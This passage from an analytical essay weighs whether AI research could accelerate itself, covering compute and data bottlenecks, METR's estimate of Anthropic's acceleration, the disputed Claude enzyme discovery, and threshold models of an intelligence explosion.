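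Anthropic seems to produce models faster than that. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training runs for three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. We can't infer from these dates how long each run took, because runs can overlap. Overlapping runs let a company produce more models per year, but a run that starts before the previous one ends can't use everything the company learns from the previous one.

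Small experiments avoid most of this delay. Karpathy's autoresearch agent gets a result every five minutes, so improvements that show up at small scale can accumulate quickly between large runs. The delay matters most for improvements that depend on scale and for anything researchers can learn only by using a finished model.

### Testing the limit directly

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue that more statistical work on company records won't settle the question, and that researchers should run experiments on AI research itself. They propose three:

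1. Measure how much software progress comes from data, by training models with controlled combinations of old and new data and algorithms.
2. Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, and see how much each group improves an algorithm.
3. Take improvements that work in small training runs and test whether they hold up in large ones.

Researchers have carried out small versions of two of these experiments. Patel and Han tested each combination of old or new data with an old or new training recipe, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how gains changed with scale. Both studies used far smaller runs than a leading company's. Ho and Whitfill expected this obstacle, because an experiment at the frontier needs a frontier company's chips.

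No one appears to have published the second experiment, which bears most directly on ρ. METR's speedrun test came close, but it compared different models under the same conditions and didn't vary the chips.

The table of ρ can help in designing such a trial. Doubling the number of researchers would reveal almost nothing, because the predicted result is nearly the same for every plausible value of ρ. With a hundredfold increase, the predictions would differ clearly. Nobody can hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but a laboratory could run 1 agent, then 10, then 100 on the same set of chips. It would have to make sure the agents didn't all try the same ideas, because the effect of duplicated work would look just like that of a compute shortage.

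### What Anthropic's acceleration can tell us

The best recent evidence is METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

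Training compute is only part of the picture. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experimental compute as well. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

This is the production function with ρ at zero and slightly unequal weights. Doubling the pace with compute fixed takes about 3.5 times as much labour, but if research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Once Tadepalli counts the growth in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 per cent to less than half. The split depends on how much research compute Anthropic actually added and on whether AI deserves credit for making the extra chips worth buying.

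METR saw no evidence of a serious limit in algorithms, compute or data that would halt progress over the next 12 months. But Infobae also reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible limits changed several times during the work. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

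Compute was also not fixed during the period METR studied. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. A company whose chip supply grows this fast may never reach the bottleneck that matters for the strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration. Its progress shows that AI and growing compute together can speed up research, not that AI can do so alone.

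### What this does to the original argument

If computing power is the bottleneck, a laboratory could have both a new architecture and a system that runs its own experiments and still not achieve self-sustaining acceleration.

Autonomous experimentation mostly increases labour. It removes the delay while a person writes code or reads a result, and it may waste fewer runs. Beyond those gains, it leaves more experiments waiting for the same chips. AI researchers also run on chips, so a company with a fixed supply has to divide it between the researchers and their experiments.

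A new architecture could help more if it learned from far fewer examples, which would make every experiment smaller, or if tiny models reliably predicted its performance at full size, which would reduce the need for large tests. An architecture that was more capable in other ways might do neither, and if its advantage appeared only at scale, the laboratory would need scarce large runs to find it. Better experimental design could also relieve the shortage while still using today's transformers.

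A shortage of compute would probably slow the loop rather than stop it. If ρ is below zero and labour is unlimited, the pace of research is proportional to experimental compute. With a fixed number of chips, research would continue at its maximum pace for a while, then slow as discoveries became harder to find. The loop could keep accelerating if the supply of chips grew.

New chips arrive slowly, though. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that customers already want more than it can supply. An AI system that found a better training method in an afternoon could use it on installed chips, but would have to wait a year or more for new ones.

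## When must the data come from the physical world?

A laboratory with enough chips can test a new training rule by training models with it. Finding out whether a new alloy will crack or a new drug will reach its target takes a physical experiment, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it. AI research can get most of the information it needs from computation, while medicine, materials science and robotics need a great deal of data from physical experiments.

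### Learning from what happens next

The best-known case for a new source of data is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning pioneer who co-authored the paper on loss of plasticity. They expect human data to run out as a source of progress in fields such as mathematics, coding and science. Developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and no existing text contains undiscovered theorems or technologies. A fixed method of generating synthetic data wouldn't help for long, because an improving model would outgrow it.

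Silver and Sutton want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Such an agent would keep learning over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would run programs, operate instruments and move robot arms as well as write text, and its rewards would depend on measured results. It could also build a world model and correct it when its predictions were wrong.

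The change in rewards matters most. At present, an expert often scores an AI's proposal before anyone has tried it, so the AI can't learn a strategy that experts underrate. A grounded reward measures what happens when the proposal is tried. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it tasted good instead of judging the recipe. People would also set the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination.

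Silver and Sutton argue that without contact with the world, an agent becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They give the example of an AI trained on expert answers from 300 years ago, which might have reasoned in Newtonian terms. Physicists got beyond those terms by running experiments.

Silver and Sutton's argument is persuasive about physics, but one of their main examples ran entirely on computers. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Even their proposal to reward an agent for a stronger material uses measurements from a simulator. They use "experience" to mean interaction with anything that responds to the agent, so their argument doesn't establish a need for physical experiments. They also think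 today's technology is a good enough foundation, given suitable algorithms, so they are arguing for new data rather than a new architecture.

Some real-world signals would teach an agent very little. One proposal is to reward an agent working on global warming according to the level of carbon dioxide in the air. That level responds to the whole world economy over years, so the agent could hardly tell which of its actions had helped.

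### What human data can still add

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) projects that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

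Finding more text wouldn't postpone the limit by much. If the whole stock is ten times the size of the largest training set, and training sets grow 2.5-fold each year, developers will reach the limit in about two and a half years. Doubling the stock would give them only nine more months. But they can still make progress after that by filtering the text better, as Patel and Han's experiments showed, or by training on it more than once.

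Developers can buy demonstrations from experts to teach a model skills that the web covers badly, but this works only while the experts are better than the model. Chan and colleagues think people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for superhuman systems.

Deployment produces data as a by-product. When a model suggests a fix for a program or machine, the user finds out whether it worked, and a company with permission to use that result can train on it. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop of this kind, in which better AI raises output, more output generates more data, and the data improves the AI. The strength of the loop is the effect of capability on output multiplied by the effect of data on capability. If a one per cent gain in capability raises output by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more data raises capability by 0.2 per cent, the product is 0.1, which is a tenth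 of the combined strength that all the loops need for acceleration.

Deployment data also reflects what customers already do with AI. Millions of repaired spreadsheets wouldn't reveal how an untested catalyst behaves.

### How many tests fit into a year

In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed minibinders, small proteins meant to latch on to a target protein, and two outside companies made and tested them. Each design session took 24 or 48 hours, and the laboratory work took weeks. The table uses assumed times of four weeks for the laboratory work and another four for people to do the design work that Claude did in two days. Each round of design and testing has to wait for the results of the previous one.

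| Test | Time for one round | Rounds in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small training run in autoresearch | 5 minutes | 105,000 |
| Small training run in the study of ten faults | 30 minutes | 17,500 |
| Proteins designed by Claude, then tested | 2 days + 4 weeks | 12 |
| Proteins designed by people, then tested | 4 weeks + 4 weeks | 6.5 |
| Full training run of a leading model | 3 months | 4 |

Cutting the design stage from four weeks to two days nearly doubles the number of protein rounds. Speeding up design further hardly helps, because even instant design would allow only 13 rounds a year. AI research has slow tests too, as the last row shows.

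A laboratory can make up some of the difference by testing many things at once. Claude's campaign produced 1,320 designs, so twelve rounds of that size in a year would give nearly 16,000 results, almost as many as a year of half-hour training runs done one after another. But an agent that receives its results in twelve batches can change its approach only twelve times.

Claude screened its designs by computer before they were tested, but only 354 bound to their targets. The best set-up had a success rate of 35 per cent, compared with the 10 to 15 per cent that Anthropic gives as typical for the field. The laboratories couldn't confirm that any of 90 designs for one bacterial protein had bound. Outside companies did the testing, but Anthropic chose the targets, most of which are well studied. Physics determines whether a protein binds, so a good enough simulation could in principle replace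 the test, but the programs Claude used were not good enough.

Laboratory measurements can also be noisy or unusable. Anthropic had to leave out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped and stuck to other things. Averaging reduces random error, but detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many measurements. An AI researcher can repeat a five-minute run four times in 20 minutes, whereas a biologist may need another batch of proteins.

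People and queues cause some of the delay. In a second test, a contract laboratory's instruments measured a chemical sample in minutes, but the finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Claude Opus 5 processed the raw files within 23 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33. Automation could remove most of a four-day wait like this one, but it can't make cells grow faster.

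### A laboratory that runs itself

In the protein campaign, people ordered the tests, and the results came back after the design sessions had ended. An automated laboratory feeds each result into the choice of the next experiment without a person in between. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is a well-known example. It makes inorganic powders in roughly this cycle:

1. Researchers supply a list of compounds that calculations predict to be stable.
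2. Software trained on published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature.
3. Robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace.
4. An X-ray instrument measures the product, and software estimates how much of it is the intended compound.
5. If the yield is too low, the software uses the results of earlier attempts to choose another recipe.

*An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the evidence and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The calculations had given each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought that about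 two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

Their criticism concerns the predictions and the reading of the X-ray patterns, not the robots, which did mix, heat and measure samples with little help. But the loop depends on reading those patterns correctly. If the software wrongly records a success, the laboratory stops trying to make that compound, and any later choice that relies on the result is based on an error. People had also chosen which compounds the A-Lab was learning to make.

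### The disputed enzyme discovery

Even when an AI system makes a discovery, it can be hard to tell how much of it came from the AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first discovery from the company's new biology laboratory, a family of reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe the search through 1.9 billion groups of related proteins that found the family. The genes for these enzymes, which Anthropic named ARTs, sit beside long runs of repeated DNA in jumbo phages, very large viruses that infect bacteria.

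About 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They collected more than 200,000 genes and picked out 20 for a closer look. People wrote the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, responded that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across them in 2022. He later shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude, which his group used for coding and writing. A bioengineer confirmed that many people in the field knew about the systems Mestre was studying. Anthropic replied that it knew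 of no earlier published description, that it hadn't trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to those transcripts.

Mestre admits that he has no proof. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he suggests that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the enzymes and guided the agents to them or, less likely in his view, that Anthropic used his data.

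Yoon and colleagues report that session transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agent did, but they don't show whether something in its training or instructions led it to look there, and Anthropic's scientists didn't describe their exact prompts. A better test would be to count how many systems the agents find among those that biologists have studied but never published or shared with an AI tool.

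The finding also drew on years of laboratory work by other people, who had collected the DNA from places such as soil and the ocean. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had already described one such enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic then relied on data from another team's 2022 experiment, which had recorded the RNA in bacteria infected by a jumbo phage. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data a year earlier and told Claude the results. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria, which produced small RNA molecules from it.

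If the agents worked as Anthropic describes, they noticed the repeats and connected them with the neighbouring genes using data that was already public. That would be a useful contribution made without a new experiment. But nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or what the system does for the virus. *Media Monitor* (2026) describes a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Working that out for this system will need more laboratory experiments.

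### Why AI research could accelerate alone

Slow laboratory work might not hold back AI research itself, because the AI research loop needs only narrow capabilities, the skills that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues contrast these with broad capabilities, which help produce everything else in the economy. For algorithmic efficiency to accelerate, its total effect on discovery must still be above one, but only narrow capabilities count towards that effect.

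For broad capabilities to accelerate too, the total must still exceed one when another term is added, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity. This term measures how efficiency's effect on broad capability changes as efficiency rises. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less, perhaps because the remaining problems need data that no algorithm can supply.

Suppose the total is 1.2 for the narrow loop and the extra term is −0.3. Efficiency accelerates because 1.2 is above one, but the total for broad capability is only 0.9, which is below one. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, its growth rate is 58 per cent higher than at the start, while the growth rate of broad capability is 21 per cent lower. Researchers inside an AI company could see progress speed up while progress in hospitals and factories slowed down.

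The narrow group could include more than AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think many parts of mathematics and coding might also accelerate because results there are easier to check. Biology depends more on slow and costly feedback.

They call the division a strong simplification, and it could fail if good research judgement depends on broad experience of the world, because a shortage of that experience could then hold back AI research as well. Hardware is another exception, because a loop that had to improve its own chips would need physical tests of materials and manufacturing, as well as new factories.

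### Can progress in AI spread to other fields?

Narrow abilities can also help in other fields. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal model took just under four weeks to make more than 30 open-source biology programs about four times faster. Speeding up code is one of the most useful skills for AI research, and here it carried over directly to biology. Anthropic had previously allowed up to $10,000 of computing for each protein target, so cheaper runs could let many more scientists do this work.

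The saving in time is much smaller. Even if those programs took up the whole two-day design stage, running them four times as fast would raise the number of protein rounds only from about 12.2 to 12.8 a year.

Choosing better experiments helps more. A laboratory must test eight designs on average to find one that binds if the success rate is 12.5 per cent, but fewer than four at the 27 per cent Claude achieved across the whole campaign. More efficient learning algorithms might also extract more from each measurement, and a company with growing revenue could pay for more laboratories. Each of these changes makes the extra term in the condition less negative.

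Nobody has measured that term, and the best examples come from a company that sells the models. Better designs can raise the number of binders per test less than fourfold, because 27 per cent of designs already bind. Once every design binds, finding binders faster would take more laboratory capacity or quicker tests. A binder is only the start of a drug, and the later tests in animals and people take far longer than four weeks.

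## Is the loop already strong enough without either?

If AI research can speed up while laboratory science stays slow, it may already be doing so with today's architectures and companies' existing data. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself. But their inputs are very uncertain, and replacing one of them with a different published value reverses the conclusion.

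### Three terms

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration adds the direct effect of efficiency on discovery to the effect that runs through capability. To connect this with real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition into a product:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

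The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, if both rates are steady. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year. Staff at the leading companies and the world's supply of AI chips have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

The group measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, the group assumes that doubling efficiency raises the score as much as doubling training compute. Among past models, each doubling of compute is associated with a rise of about 4.5 points. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the response is 4.5 / ln(2), or about 6.5.

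Nobody has measured how much research effort responds to capability, so the group works out how large that response would have to be. With the other terms at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

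The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that comes to:

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

This is about 9 per cent a point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold (e^(16/6.5)).

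### How much depends on the inputs

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. It comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Estimates of efficiency growth vary just as much. Ho's more recent best guess is tenfold a year for all software progress, while the work of Gundlach and colleagues implies about 1.5-fold a year for small training runs. The table shows the product of the three terms for different combinations, with research effort still tripling each year:

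| Productivity gain over 16 points | Efficiency grows 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2× | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4× | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12× | 0.37 | 1.01 | 2.12 |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the fourfold gain is more than enough, and even a gain of 3.2 times would do.

Other corrections lower the total. Making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by less than fourfold, because chips contribute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers also account for a third of research effort, the fourfold gain multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is only 3 per cent per point.

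Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows what share of its spending goes to this inference. Suppose running AI researchers takes a tenth of a company's research budget and grows 100-fold in a year, while everything else triples. Research effort then grows at a rate of 0.9 × ln(3) + 0.1 × ln(100), or about 1.45, compared with ln(3), or about 1.10, if all of it triples. Unless efficiency also grows faster, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.76.

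However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent a point, but the latest rate would be ln(2)/4, or about 17 per cent, which would already put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

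They also suggest a way to estimate the response without relying on self-reported productivity. Older data on the trade-off between training and inference imply that one point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is that figure multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running them. At 30 per cent, the company would have to spend just over half its research budget on AI researchers to reach the threshold, while at 15 per cent even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. The data date from 2023, so these numbers are only a guide, but they show that a company could move closer to the threshold by spending a larger share of its research budget on AI researchers.

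The 6.5 is also doubtful, because better algorithms can't fully replace more compute if many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or compute, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further adds nothing. But researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for methods that suit small runs instead.

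### Where a new architecture or new data would help

The formula has no term for architecture or experimental data. With the fourfold figure, it gives 0.56, and raising each of the three terms by just over a fifth would bring the result to one.

A new architecture could raise the return to research by making new easy improvements possible. It could also raise the response of capability to efficiency, if each later gain in efficiency increased capability more than it does now. A single jump in efficiency would raise neither. An architecture that trained models ten times as efficiently would add about 15 points to the index, but growth would then fade as before if the three terms stayed the same.

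Autonomous experimentation would mainly make research effort respond more strongly to capability, because a better model could speed up the whole cycle without waiting for people to run tests and read the results. Training needs data as well as compute, so a data shortage would make each gain in efficiency add less to capability. New data could prevent that.

Ordinary progress can raise the same terms. For example, cheaper inference lets a company run more AI researchers, who can then make inference cheaper still. Cunningham and colleagues show that this extra loop could push the total above one even if the main loop fell short. They think the extra loop is weak now, because the agents in METR's speedrun test found little more after spending a few thousand dollars.

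Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold. His ratio divides the research gain that a better AI system passes on to its successor by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In his main example, that rate is:

2 / (frontier − capability)

Suppose the frontier, the most that the present research paradigm can achieve, is 1 and the gain is 5. When capability is 0.2, progress gets harder at a rate of 2.5, so the ratio of gain to that rate is 2 and improvements build on one another. When capability reaches 0.6, the ratio has fallen to 1 and the acceleration ends. If a new architecture moved the frontier to 1.5 at that point, the ratio would rise to 2.25. On this model, AI research might not need a new architecture to start accelerating but might need one to keep accelerating.

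The calculation for Anthropic may also be too narrow, because companies learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, a group of companies can cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at either one leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each company's loop would fade on its own, but together they have a ratio of 1.1.

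### If AI did all the research

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, take the possibility of an intelligence explosion more seriously. They consider what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a working day of research. If AI systems were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers. The group says this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

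As in Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling efficiency would double this workforce. Research effort would then rise in proportion to efficiency, and the last two terms of the formula would multiply to one. Progress would accelerate only if r, the return to research effort, were above one.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages to project how fast software would improve. In their projection, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

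That projection assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck. The group lists four kinds of friction that could prevent it:

- Ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need compute, and training needs data.
- Some tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some processes, such as long training runs, take time however many researchers there are.

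The estimate of r covers only the first of these. The evidence on compute is mixed, as Whitfill and Wu's opposite results showed. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could overcome the problem of tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody knows which tasks will take longest to automate. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on slow processes, though a company might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run.

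The estimates of r are also imprecise. The 90 per cent intervals for two of the three areas extend below one, in one case to 0.38. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the duplication on the list. If doubling the number of researchers exactly doubled the rate and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

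These values look inconsistent with the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, but the two groups count effort differently when they calculate the ratio of progress to effort. Cunningham's group includes the growth in chips, whereas Ho and Whitfill count the people publishing papers in each area. If efficiency triples each year and the number of authors grows 1.8-fold, the return is ln(3)/ln(1.8), or about 1.9. Part of that progress may have depended on the added chips. Chan and colleagues accept that r would be lower with compute fixed. They also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, so the true value could be higher.

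The two groups reach different conclusions more because of the assumption of full automation than because of the difference between 1 and 1.9. With the fourfold productivity gain, putting 1.2 to 1.9 into the formula gives a total of 0.68 to 1.07, which is still below or close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that present gains are too small for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

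### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Their projection treats many mediocre AI researchers as equal to a smaller number of excellent ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, because no number of first-year students could replace a great researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

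Efficiency gains alone can't sustain an acceleration. On Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, if AI could do half of all research tasks for free, research would speed up by at most about six times, because people would still have to do the other half.

Capability alone fails for a different reason. If a company's AI learns to do more kinds of task but each chip does no more work, the company only spreads the same chips over more tasks. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 then never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of labour.

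Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above one for an acceleration. For efficiency, he divides the yearly growth in AI work per unit of compute (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. At that return, doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain an acceleration requires.

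He measures capability with METR's time horizons, the length of task a model completes half the time. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend that comes from extra training compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

Both numbers could easily be wrong. The 95 per cent intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading the 49 per cent figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws, which is the more reliable result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the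 outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

If he is right, a new architecture might help most by making models cheaper to run, rather than giving them an ability they lack. But the capability estimate relies on software and research tasks that METR can score, and on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. A model could complete increasingly long tasks of this kind without learning which experiments are worth running. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute and assumes that people always do some of the work, so it can't describe a fully automated laboratory.

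### How long each cycle takes

All these calculations treat progress as continuous, though AI improves in steps. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. A literal explosion requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, but even then it may not shrink fast enough. Suppose successive cycles take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth cycle taking 12/n months. Ten cycles take 35 months and a hundred take 62, but the total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many are complete.

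Ord thinks it more likely that the generation time will reach a minimum. If each cycle made AI 50 per cent better, and automation cut the cycle from a year to a month but no further, progress would rise from 1.5-fold a year to 1.5^12, or about 130-fold, a year. It would then be very fast but no longer accelerating, and would stay at that rate until research ran into some other limit. Ord similarly says that a constant tenfold speed-up could bring many of the dangers of an explosion without being one.

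Ord also shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. A total of 0.56 today is evidence against an explosion, but the total could rise later, and a total above 1 could fall. He therefore recommends tracking how the total changes and how far companies can cut the generation time.

The cycle time limits how fast even a loop above the threshold can grow. In Burtsev's model, if the ratio is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to speed up research, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double, however many people and chips the company adds. If the ratio were just above the threshold, growth would be even slower and hard to tell from ordinary progress.

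### Is research already accelerating?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. This is clearly true in the loose sense that AI is helping to build better AI. But his company, Anthropic, has found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a much smaller speed-up.

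In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If new models score higher on general benchmarks but do little better on real research, gains in capability add less to research effort than staff surveys suggest. But difficult debugging is only part of research, and a model that fails at it can still save a laboratory a lot of time on routine work.

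Fast progress wouldn't settle the question either. Burtsev points out that more money, people and chips can speed up research without strengthening the loop. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. They also want a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to productivity.
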